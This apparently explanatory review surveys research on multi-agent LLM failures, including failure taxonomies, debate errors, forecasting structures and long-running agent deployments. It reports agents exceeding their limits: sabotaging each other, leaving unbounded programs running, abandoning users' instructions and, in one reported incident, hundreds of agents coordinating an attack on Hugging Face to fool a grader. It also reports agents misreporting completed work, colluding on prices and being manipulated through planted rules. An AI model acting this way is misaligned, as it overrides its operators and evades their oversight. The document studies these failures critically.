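| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps that are already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
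| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking the work incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking only part of the work, or none | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. A run in which one agent repeats a step and another stops too early counts in two rows. The same failures also appear in successful runs, so a label doesn't show that the failure spoiled the result.

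The percentages also changed between versions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the earlier figures of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three groups. The groups rank in the same order in both versions, but a difference of a few points between groups or frameworks means little if a revision can move the figures that far.

### A failed login

One of the failed runs comes from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which a supervisor agent sends requests to agents that each operate one app. To get some contact details, the supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway without telling the supervisor, and the login failed. The supervisor didn't ask what the app required, the agents went back and forth without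 fixing the username, and the task failed.

At least three of the 14 failure types fit this run. The phone agent withheld information and acted against what it had just read, and the supervisor didn't ask for clarification. A single agent with the user's details and the documentation in one history couldn't have withheld information, because it would have had no other agent to inform, but it could still have read one format and used another.

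Verification can also fail in simple ways. In ChatDev, agents play the staff of a small software company and review each other's code. When asked for a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4", they produced one that takes pairs of coordinates. In one case, a chess program passed ChatDev's checks because it compiled, but the checks didn't test it against the rules of chess, and it had bugs when it ran.

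### When the group doesn't correct itself

MAST covers whole systems, including their prompts and stopping rules. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers only the agents' conversation. Its 7,300 tasks came from eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming and questions that require several facts. Groups usually had three, five or seven agents and up to five rounds of conversation, and some had assigned roles, search tools or a supervisor. The agents ran on open models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

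The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong. Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy, published in October 2026, from the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round, so it leaves out groups that agreed on a wrong answer immediately. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each debate and did most of the labelling, and the researchers removed redundant labels by hand. To check the taxonomy, three people each described what went wrong in 200 failed debates before seeing it, and 93.4% of the errors they noticed fitted one of its detailed labels.

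The taxonomy has six broad categories. The table gives the share of debates with at least one failure in each category. The last two columns leave out programming and compare failed debates with 500 that ended correctly.

| Category | All failed debates | Failed, without programming | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery (not repairing an error after a chance to do so) | 94.9% | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus (agreeing or deciding badly) | 83.4% | 93% | 51% |
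| Coordination (poor moderation, roles or turn-taking) | 53.0% | 53% | 14% |
| Tools and evidence | 44.5% | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning and understanding the task | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication (not sharing or challenging points) | 14.2% | 18.4% | 34.6% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them. But their figure for recovery is less informative than it looks, because they define a recovery failure as not repairing an error or not preserving a better-supported answer. Nearly every debate that ends with a wrong answer will therefore include one.

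The comparison with successful debates also uses two different prompts. For failed debates, Pitre and colleagues told the labelling model that the debate had failed and asked it to explain why. For successful ones, they withheld the outcome and asked it to identify any errors. They think this difference explains why communication errors appear more often in the successful debates, and they interpret only large gaps between the two groups.

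Some of the large gaps may have the same cause. Another part of the study used 152 questions that one group had answered correctly and another incorrectly, and a model labelled both debates without knowing the outcome. It found premature consensus, in which agents agree before checking, in 134 of the 304 debates, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect ones. In the earlier comparison, premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The 152-question test is the fairer of the two, although they also differ in labelling model and mix of questions. It suggests that agreeing too early may mostly be a sign of a hard question, or of a careless group that is often right anyway.

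### How errors spread, and when they can be caught

Errors often follow one another in these debates. After a premature consensus, agents ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of cases, 2.79 times the rate of about 4% at the same stage of comparable debates. They ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.62 times the usual rate. Of the debates in which agents ignored a tool's result, 70.7% later reached a premature consensus, but this was only 1.37 times the usual rate because premature consensus was common anyway. These are correlations within failed debates, and a difficult question could produce both errors.

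The number of errors peaked in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers. This is partly because some errors, such as copying a peer or ignoring a peer's correction, can't happen before then. Agents usually corrected local mistakes, such as misreading the question or making an unsupported assumption. They rarely abandoned a wrong framing of the whole problem once the group had kept it despite a correction.

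Debates still corrected more answers than they spoiled. Across the datasets, 20.7% of debates went from a wrong initial majority to a right final answer, and 3.6% did the reverse. Groups lost more right majorities than they gained only on ethics questions. Some of the corrections may not have needed a conversation, because Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents also improve when they reconsider alone, and Pitre and colleagues didn't compare debate with reconsidering alone.

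They also tried to predict three kinds of error one round before the errors began. Their program uses 40 numbers, such as how many agents changed their answer and how confident they claimed to be, and doesn't read the messages. Premature consensus occurred in 134 of 304 debates. The program warned in time in about 92 of those (69%) and gave about 62 false alarms, so 60% of its warnings were right. Its accuracy was 66%, compared with 56% for never giving a warning.

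When predicting whether a group would fail to recover after a disagreement, the program was right 58% of the time, barely better than the 55% from never warning. It was 89% accurate at predicting failed recovery after an agent answered "unknown", but a simple rule that warns whenever an agent says "unknown" did about as well, catching 92% of cases with 74% of its warnings right. The paper's introduction claims "very high recall", but in the results, the methods with very high recall are simple rules that warn about nearly every debate.

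A warning is also a poor predictor of a wrong answer, because premature consensus was about as common in debates that ended in a correct answer as in those that didn't. Pitre and colleagues suggest checking evidence or asking the agents again after a warning, but they didn't test whether this improves the answers.

Immediate agreement among the agents is an easier signal to obtain. Groups that agreed in the first round were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for groups that needed more rounds. The agents' stated confidence was less useful, because it rose more in debates that ended in a wrong answer (by 10.5 points out of 100) than in those that ended in a right one (5.5 points).

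### Where the two lists agree

The two taxonomies overlap most on failures to verify. MAST's incomplete and incorrect verification correspond to agents that agree without verifying, which Pitre and colleagues found in about a third of failed debates. Both also include ignored input. Withheld information is rare in both, at 0.85% of MAST's failures and 29 of the 3,211 failed debates.

Many of the other failures differ because the tasks differ. Repeating steps and not knowing when to stop are two of MAST's three most common failures in system design, but a debate has few steps to repeat, and the program ends it. Pitre and colleagues say that their debates don't cover software-development agents or agents that work mainly through files and tools. Their percentages are also shares of debates, while MAST's are shares of failures, so comparing the two directly would be misleading.

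Different names can also hide similar failures. Under the October taxonomy, only one debate is labeled as sycophancy, but 1,053 have the label for agents that agree because others agree. Yao and colleagues would probably have counted that behavior as sycophancy.

We can't tell from either list which failures persist in the strongest current models. The agents in the 2026 taxonomy were small or medium-sized open models, several of them about as old as MAST's. The taxonomy does show that poor checking and ignored corrections also occur outside MAST's frameworks. The closest evidence for a 2026 frontier model comes from a study of forecasting.

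### The same model in five structures

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, organised Claude Opus 4.6 agents in five ways and asked each group to estimate probabilities for the same 100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The groups had the same model, tools and most of the same prompt. All the questions were about events after the model's training data ended, and web search was off.

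They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happened scores 0.04, and lower scores are better.

| Structure | How the agents work | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn | 0.153 | $0.36 |
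| Independent group | Three agents forecast separately, and the program combines the results | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | A planner gives parts of the question to three specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Three agents read each other's forecasts and revise them | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Three agents revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The market price scored 0.152, slightly better than any of the groups. The agents could see that price, so a group could do well by staying close to it. None of the differences between structures was statistically significant, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the gaps between the consensus structure and the others would take about 500 questions. They also didn't test an agent working alone, so the study doesn't show whether a group does better than one agent.

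They had also predicted how each structure would fail, using a standard way to split the score:

Brier score = UNC + REL − RES

UNC is the uncertainty in the questions, which was 0.249 for every group. REL is calibration error, or how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. RES measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. For the pipeline, UNC + REL − RES is 0.249 + 0.013 − 0.109 = 0.153.

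Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expected debate and consensus to reduce RES by pulling the agents towards one view, and these two structures had the lowest values (0.100 and 0.094). They also expected an orchestrator to improve calibration, but its calibration error was the second highest, at 0.025. Each probability range contained about ten questions, so any of these values could change a good deal in a second run.

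Three questions on which the structures disagreed most illustrate these failures. On a question about the price of crude oil, where the answer turned out to be yes, the market price put the chance at 59% and the pipeline put it at 85%, but debate ended at 12% and consensus at 15%. On whether Renate Reinsve would get a Best Actress nomination, which she did, four structures gave 83–87%, while the consensus group started with a range of views and settled on 35%. On a bet about an American football game, four structures answered 50% because they had no useful information. The pipeline answered 25% and was wrong, because its last agent treated the empty analysis it had received as a reason to take a side.

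The first two cases resemble the premature consensus of the October taxonomy, and the third resembles MAST's missing verification, so both kinds of failure can still occur with a strong model from 2026. The cases don't show how often these failures occur, because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov picked them for their large disagreement. A few such questions also have a big effect on the averages. By the published figures, the oil question alone accounts for more than two fifths of the gap between debate and the pipeline. It is also unclear whether persuasion caused debate's low forecast without knowing the agents' starting positions, which the study's published traces could show.

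### Is the team at fault, or its members?

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that 79% of the failures in MAST come from specification and coordination rather than from limits of the model. The number is the sum of MAST's first two groups in the older version. But those groups describe what went wrong, and the labels can't show whether a better model would have avoided it. (They also write that these systems fail "in production" 41–87% of the time, a range that comes from MAST's benchmark tests.)

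Many of these failures don't require a second agent. A single agent can repeat steps, fail to recognize when to stop, disobey the task or act against its own reasoning, and these four types make up 53.1% of MAST's failures. MAST classifies the last type as misalignment between agents, although it describes one agent's reasoning and action. The two types that most clearly depend on another agent, withholding information and ignoring input, make up less than 3%. Working in a group may still make the other failures more likely, for instance if messages fill the history until an agent loses track, but showing that would require a single-agent baseline for each type.

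Some failures are even more basic, such as badly formatted output and blank answers. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first recruits a team by listing its members in a fixed format. With Qwen2.5-14B, badly formatted output caused 22–57% of the failures, depending on the set of questions. In the October study, 46.3% of debates had at least one answer of "unknown", and more than a third of those answers were blank. A stronger model would probably avoid many of these errors without any change to the team.

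Missing information can also look like bad teamwork. In the October study, access to supporting texts cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. It also made premature consensus and wrong framing less common. Neither going from three agents to seven nor adding a supervisor significantly changed the failure rate. On one of these sets, three agents scored 71% with assigned roles and 39% without, but one of the roles came with access to the texts, which may explain the gain. Groups in which every agent had that access scored 74%.

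The best evidence that design matters is that changing it improved results with the same model. Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev on 32 programming tasks. In the original version, an agent in a junior role could end a discussion before the group had addressed all the requirements. Rewriting the roles so that only the senior agent could end it raised the share of tasks solved from 25.0% to 34.4%. The other change sent the work back for further rounds until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviewers' points had been addressed, or until it reached a limit. This raised the share to 40.6%.

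They argue from this that better models alone won't be enough, just as an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. The gains are encouraging but small, at three and five more programs out of 32, and could be due to chance. The second change also gave the agents more attempts, so some of its benefit may come from extra computation.

A successful fix doesn't show where the fault was, either, because clear instructions can make up for a weak model and a strong model can often cope with vague instructions. One could test this by running the old and new versions of ChatDev with both an old and a current model. If the current model solved as many tasks in the old version as in the new one, the redesign would mostly have been compensating for the old model's weaknesses. With the model Cemri and colleagues used, even the better of the two changes left 19 of the 32 tasks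 unsolved.

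## What happens when agents run for days with real tools and accounts?

Most of the agents described so far ran for only a few rounds of conversation and could do little except write text. In 2026, researchers began to study agents that keep memories in files, have email accounts, run programs and meet the same agents again days later. These setups are closer to how companies want to use agents, but the results are harder to interpret because people also talk to the agents and often cause the reported behaviour.

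### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks and had twenty AI researchers try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), an email account and long-term memory. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. The agents talked to people and to each other on Discord, a messaging platform. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at set intervals so it can act without waiting for a message.

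In practice, people initiated most of what the agents did, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not try to measure how often each kind happens. This table covers five episodes involving more than one agent.

| Episode | What a person did | What the agents did unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-day exchange | Told Ash and Flux to answer each other's every message with their thoughts and a question | Designed a coordination protocol; Flux scheduled a task to check for messages indefinitely |
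| Mistaken identity | Asked Ash to compare notes with Flux | Flux took its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code |
| Planted rules | Persuaded Ash to save a link to a "constitution" that the person could edit, then added harmful rules | Ash gave Jarvis the link and explained the rules |
| False alarm | Emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and to have lost control of his accounts | Both checked with the owner's Discord account, then endorsed each other's judgement |
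| File request | Asked Doug and Mira to move a file | Doug, which had refused, warned Mira, which had complied |

The nine-day exchange used few tokens for its length, about 60,000 in total, or fewer than 7,000 a day. By comparison, a single heavily rude debate between Mistral agents involved reading an estimated 48,300. The agents in the nine-day exchange were also following an instruction that had no end point. In an earlier incident, an owner saw two agents replying to each other without pause, panicked and shut one down, but a person had in fact been prompting them every few messages.

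The programs that agents left running are a bigger concern. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The programs would have kept using its owner's server until somebody noticed them. Not recognising when to stop is also one of the most common failures in MAST, but the benchmark runs in that taxonomy eventually ended.

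The planted rules, which the researcher disguised as holidays, are the clearest case of one agent passing bad practice to another. On one of these holidays, Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, so it sent Flux a manipulative email. Ash was following instructions when it sent the email, but it shared the rules with Jarvis on its own initiative, though only after other agents had asked about the constitution. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis acted on the rules, so the episode shows how a harmful instruction can reach a second agent, but not whether that agent will obey it.

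Doug and Mira were right to reject the false alarm, but their check could not have detected a real intruder, who would also have told them through their owner's Discord account that everything was fine. One of them called their agreement "good redundancy", but they ran on the same model and relied on the same check. As Liu and colleagues' formula describes, agents that make the same errors offer little more protection than one agent.

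In the file request, one agent's influence over another was helpful. The owner had only reminded Doug and Mira to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug noticed that the same researcher had approached both of them and warned Mira, which agreed to stop complying with such requests and asked the owner for guidance. It is less clear whether Mira would have resisted a bad warning. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told Ash to spread a fabricated accusation against a named person, and Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list.

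### Who is writing on Moltbook?

Ash also had an account on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. At its owner's request, it posted about the day it disabled its own email to protect a stranger's secret. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Readers can't be sure that an agent decided to write any particular Moltbook post, so what looks like agents policing each other may not be.

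The forum opened in January 2026 and became famous when its members appeared to found a religion and declare humanity obsolete. Security researchers soon found that about 17,000 human accounts operated its claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists reported that a flaw let people post as any agent. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the forum, warns that checks on whether an agent or a person ran an account were weak or absent.

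Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person will prompt it at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. Li also traced six viral episodes, including the religion, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

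The upper threshold makes some sense. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with a fixed probability q each time, its CoV is √(1 − q), which is always below 1. So an agent that sometimes skips posting won't count as human-influenced, as long as its probability of posting stays the same.

Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown of the forum, after which the operators had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the forum reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, which fits the idea that attentive people were behind them. But the shutdown alone could make a regular account look irregular. An agent that made 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one gap of 44 hours, would have a CoV of about 1.5 if the calculation included that gap. Other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, had no significant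 association with timing. Li takes this to mean that they capture different kinds of influence, but it also means that they don't confirm the timing measure.

The shares are therefore rough estimates, but the evidence of human involvement is strong. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, so an average over comments from those weeks may partly reflect the behavior of a few automated accounts.

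### Polite, or just not listening?

Agents on Moltbook wrote a great deal but seldom had conversations. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days and found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms, and 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

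Agents may have talked past each other because of their instructions. Each agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked six changes to these instructions and found that advice such as upvoting good posts had little effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of how agents would socialise if left to themselves. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) offers another explanation for the lack of conflict: training on human approval makes models write agreeable text unless a prompt discourages it.

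Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, used an LLM judge to label hostile posts and comments, meaning those openly antagonistic towards another agent, in data covering 148,000 agents. Hostile posts were about as common as on Reddit, but hostile comments were much rarer. Hostility tended to cluster. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were also hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise.

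Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but a divisive topic could provoke both the first hostile message and the later ones. Testing this would require adding hostile comments to randomly chosen threads. The level of hostility is also uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a different classifier and found conflict in only 0.01% of the relations it labelled between messages. Disagreement should be more common than open antagonism, so it is hard to see how both classifiers could be right.

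The Moltbook studies don't test Mangold's finding that rudeness makes debates longer. Unlike his debaters, agents on Moltbook can ignore an insult, and most hostile comments received no reply. Moltbook agents also share no task that an insult could delay, so the forum's low hostility can't be used to estimate how much an insult would delay a group that has work to finish.

The evidence on conformity is mixed. In February, posts for trading a digital token flooded the forum and made up 57.2% of all posts in the data. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood in communities with other interests, and 34% of those posts were complaints. They describe the complaints as agents enforcing norms, although their data can't show how many came from people.

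They also report that agents drift from their stated personalities after a popular post. Among 9,214 agents, the average similarity between posts and profile fell from 0.345 before the agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it. This resembles what El and Zou found when they trained models on an audience's choices, but the upvotes may not be the cause here. Agents' activity also drifted from their profiles over time, and the study did not compare these agents with others that spent as long on the forum without a popular post.

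### Many agents, one codebase

Agents with a job to do have more reason to respond to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents. The company tested only its own models and gives few details of its methods, but several of the tasks ran for hours on real software.

In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent then decided which findings were valid and new. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million. A group running on Opus 4.8 found 41.

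The group with Mythos Preview found about three times as many flaws per token as the lone agents. However, each lone agent had to search an assigned part of the code, while the group could look anywhere and made about half of its finds outside those parts. When Anthropic counted only flaws in code that both had searched, the two methods seemed comparable. So most of the group's advantage may have come from choosing where to look, which agents could also do without a forum.

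Coordination was harder when the agents' work had to fit together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were consistently bad. It made little difference whether the prompt let the agents form their own teams, told them which types of team to form, or made one agent chief executive. Cemri and colleagues had improved ChatDev slightly by rewriting its roles, but ChatDev had far fewer agents and a simpler task.

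The models also failed in different ways. In the groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, most of which were never merged, often because they conflicted with other changes. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes merged. Their games were also poor, so a smooth process was evidently not enough to produce a good game.

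### The same idea, eighteen times

When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another group, Anthropic asked each agent to create something impressive, and more than half built either a program that simulates light or a compiler that can compile itself.

Anthropic calls these failures of conformity, but the agents that picked the same name had only just started, so they probably chose it independently. This is closer to the agreement among Bertalanič and Fortuna's identical agents before they debated.

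Agents that make similar choices can overload a shared system even if each choice would be harmless alone. In one test, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or more than 20,000 requests per accepted job.

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a market where each set its own prices and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, whereas prices in the markets of Bichler and colleagues stayed high without any agreement. Without a private channel, Anthropic's agents used a public board to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. But sellers with identical costs would also reach the same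 price if they competed fiercely. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price was above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

### Trusting the wrong agent, or the wrong majority

Two further experiments tested how well agents judge what others tell them. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could in principle catch the liar. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

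In the second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Over 400 runs per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, which shows that dividing the information caused the failure.

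These results support the earlier finding that groups settle on an answer too early, and show that this can still happen with models from 2026. Both failure taxonomies found that agents rarely withhold information, but withholding may matter more when each agent holds a fact that nobody else can look up. Or perhaps the agents did mention their facts and the rest of the group ignored them. Counting how often the decisive fact appeared in the discussion would help explain the failures.

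### Three agents with incompatible orders

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model access to the same server. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language and started with no indication that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They locked rivals out of their accounts, wrote programs to shut down rivals' work, and disguised their own programs. Only one agent could win, because the program could not be in three languages at once. Nobody had told the agents this, whereas those in the Hunger Game Debate were told in their prompt that only one could win. Sabotage was rare in *The Energy Society*, where agents gained nothing from it.

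The models differed more in how the conflicts ended. Agents on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many truces, agents removed their harmful programs, apologised in writing and asked for a human to decide. In some runs, though, agents on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 made peace only after locking the others out.

A truce also didn't always serve the people who assigned the tasks. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three languages. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions without asking anyone. Anthropic classified how the conflicts ended but didn't measure tone, so this experiment doesn't show what harm insults do either.

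### Seven hundred agents join an attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents cooperated against the company's interests. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks and had intended to keep them isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI gave it access to the agents' messages and transcripts.

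The agents divided up the work and sometimes put the group ahead of themselves. One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and some joined experiments that could have made them fail their own task, because the results would help the rest. No experiment described so far produced cooperation on this scale. The agents on Moltbook had little to gain from each other, and those building a game kept getting in each other's way. Many of the agents in OpenAI's test had been given impossible tasks by accident, so they shared an interest in finding a way to fool the program that graded them.

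The incident fits Zeng and Rudzicz's finding that many models accept secret help at a third party's expense. In their games, a single model that refused could block many alliances, but one refusal has much less effect when hundreds of other agents are available. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

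It is less clear how much the agents influenced each other's decision to join. They may have joined because so many others had, or because they ran on similar models, faced the same obstacle and would have accepted the plan from anyone. METR's main set of transcripts includes only agents that took part in the exchange, so it can't be used to compare them with agents that had impossible tasks but remained isolated. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of the reading, so the rough size of the group is more certain than its members' reasons for joining.

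## What should someone deploying several agents do differently?

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but most developers connect theirs on purpose. Those developers can decide whether using several agents is worthwhile, what to tell the agents and what to record.

The table grades the measures that follow from the experiments. "Replicated" means at least two research groups found the effect behind the measure, and "single study" means one did. "Inference" means the measure follows from experimental findings but nobody has tested whether it works.

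| Measure | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use a group only if it beats one agent, or a vote among independent answers, on the same budget | Replicated | More test runs |
| Put all the relevant facts in one agent's prompt | Replicated | One agent may cope badly with corrupted material |
| Use a group for work that splits into separate parts | Single study | Several times as many turns |
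| Don't threaten agents with elimination | Single study | None known |
| Collect independent answers before any discussion | Single study | Copies of one model may share a mistake |
| Limit the length of criticism | Single study | Less room to explain subtle errors |
| Vary who speaks first | Inference, though several studies found order effects | Running both orders doubles the cost |
| Record what each agent read and what it answered | Inference | Storage and privacy |
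| Limit turns and tokens for the whole group | Inference | Unfinished work |
| Test in stages before release | Inference | Delay |

### One agent or several?

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in four kinds of group, 260 combinations in all. This table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models. The last two columns are relative changes from the single agent's score.

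| Task | One agent | Best group | Change, best group | Change, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (coordinator) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (no conversation) | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (coordinator and peer messages) | −2% | −15% |
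| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (coordinator and peer messages) | −39% | −70% |

The extremes are easy to explain from the transcripts. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while a second went through company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a lone agent built a wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting. In a group, one agent was given the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third did anything necessary.

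The gain in financial analysis may come partly from searching for longer. Kim and colleagues report the same average number of reasoning tokens for groups and lone agents, but across all the tasks, groups with a coordinator averaged 27.7 turns and lone agents averaged 7.2, so the groups could search more. Having a lone agent search for as many turns as the group would show how much of the gain remains.

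As a rule of thumb, they also suggest adding agents only when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks. On software and command-line tasks, this rule predicted whether the best group would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. But each combination had only 20 tasks and a margin of error of around 20 points. The relationship behind the rule was also no longer statistically significant once they accounted for similarities between results on the same benchmark. Office tasks don't fit the rule, because the best group outperformed a single agent that solved 62.9% of them.

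Luck can produce part of such a pattern. If a lone agent has a bad run, its score is too low and the group's gain over it looks too large. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* gives a formula for the slope that researchers would measure when they compare gains with single-agent scores:

measured slope = λβ − (1 − λ)

Here β is the true slope, and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects ability rather than luck. If λ is 0.8 and ability has no effect on the gain (β = 0), the measured slope is still −0.2, so weaker agents would seem to gain more from working in a group.

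The same paper tests the rule in customer service, where a coordinator talked to a simulated customer and directed two other agents. In the 13 combinations of model and task that passed the main technical checks, the group did worse than one agent in 12 and about the same in the other. The rule predicts a gain below the 45% line, but in the two combinations clearly below it, the group lost by 13 and 22 points. A better-designed group might have lost by less, because the coordinator had to plan without seeing how the tools worked, and the agent with the tools carried out only a quarter of the coordinator's orders exactly as written. With the token limit removed, the group at best matched one agent, while using 5.5 times the typical number of tokens.

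*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found little benefit in using a group of agents to answer questions that require several facts. Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five kinds of group the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. With 1,000 thinking tokens, one agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of group 38.8%. With 10,000, the figures were 42.6% and 42.3%. Groups did better on average only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning.

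Their theoretical explanation is a result called the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Y is the correct answer, C is everything that one agent can read, and M is the messages that agents write from C. I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so passing messages can lose information but can't add any. But a real model may not use everything in its prompt. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a chain of agents did better than a single agent. With 30% replaced, or with irrelevant sentences added, the single agent still did better. They ran this test on only one model, Qwen3-30B.

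### What is a fair comparison?

Someone deploying a group of agents should compare it with a vote among several answers or a baseline with a matched budget, not just with a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela described above. Groups had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat a vote among several answers. Across 474 comparisons with votes or matched budgets, groups failed to come out ahead in 74%. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the 74% isn't the failure rate of groups in general.

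Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for how many independent answers cost as much as one debate. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads its peers' messages from the previous round, the number is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

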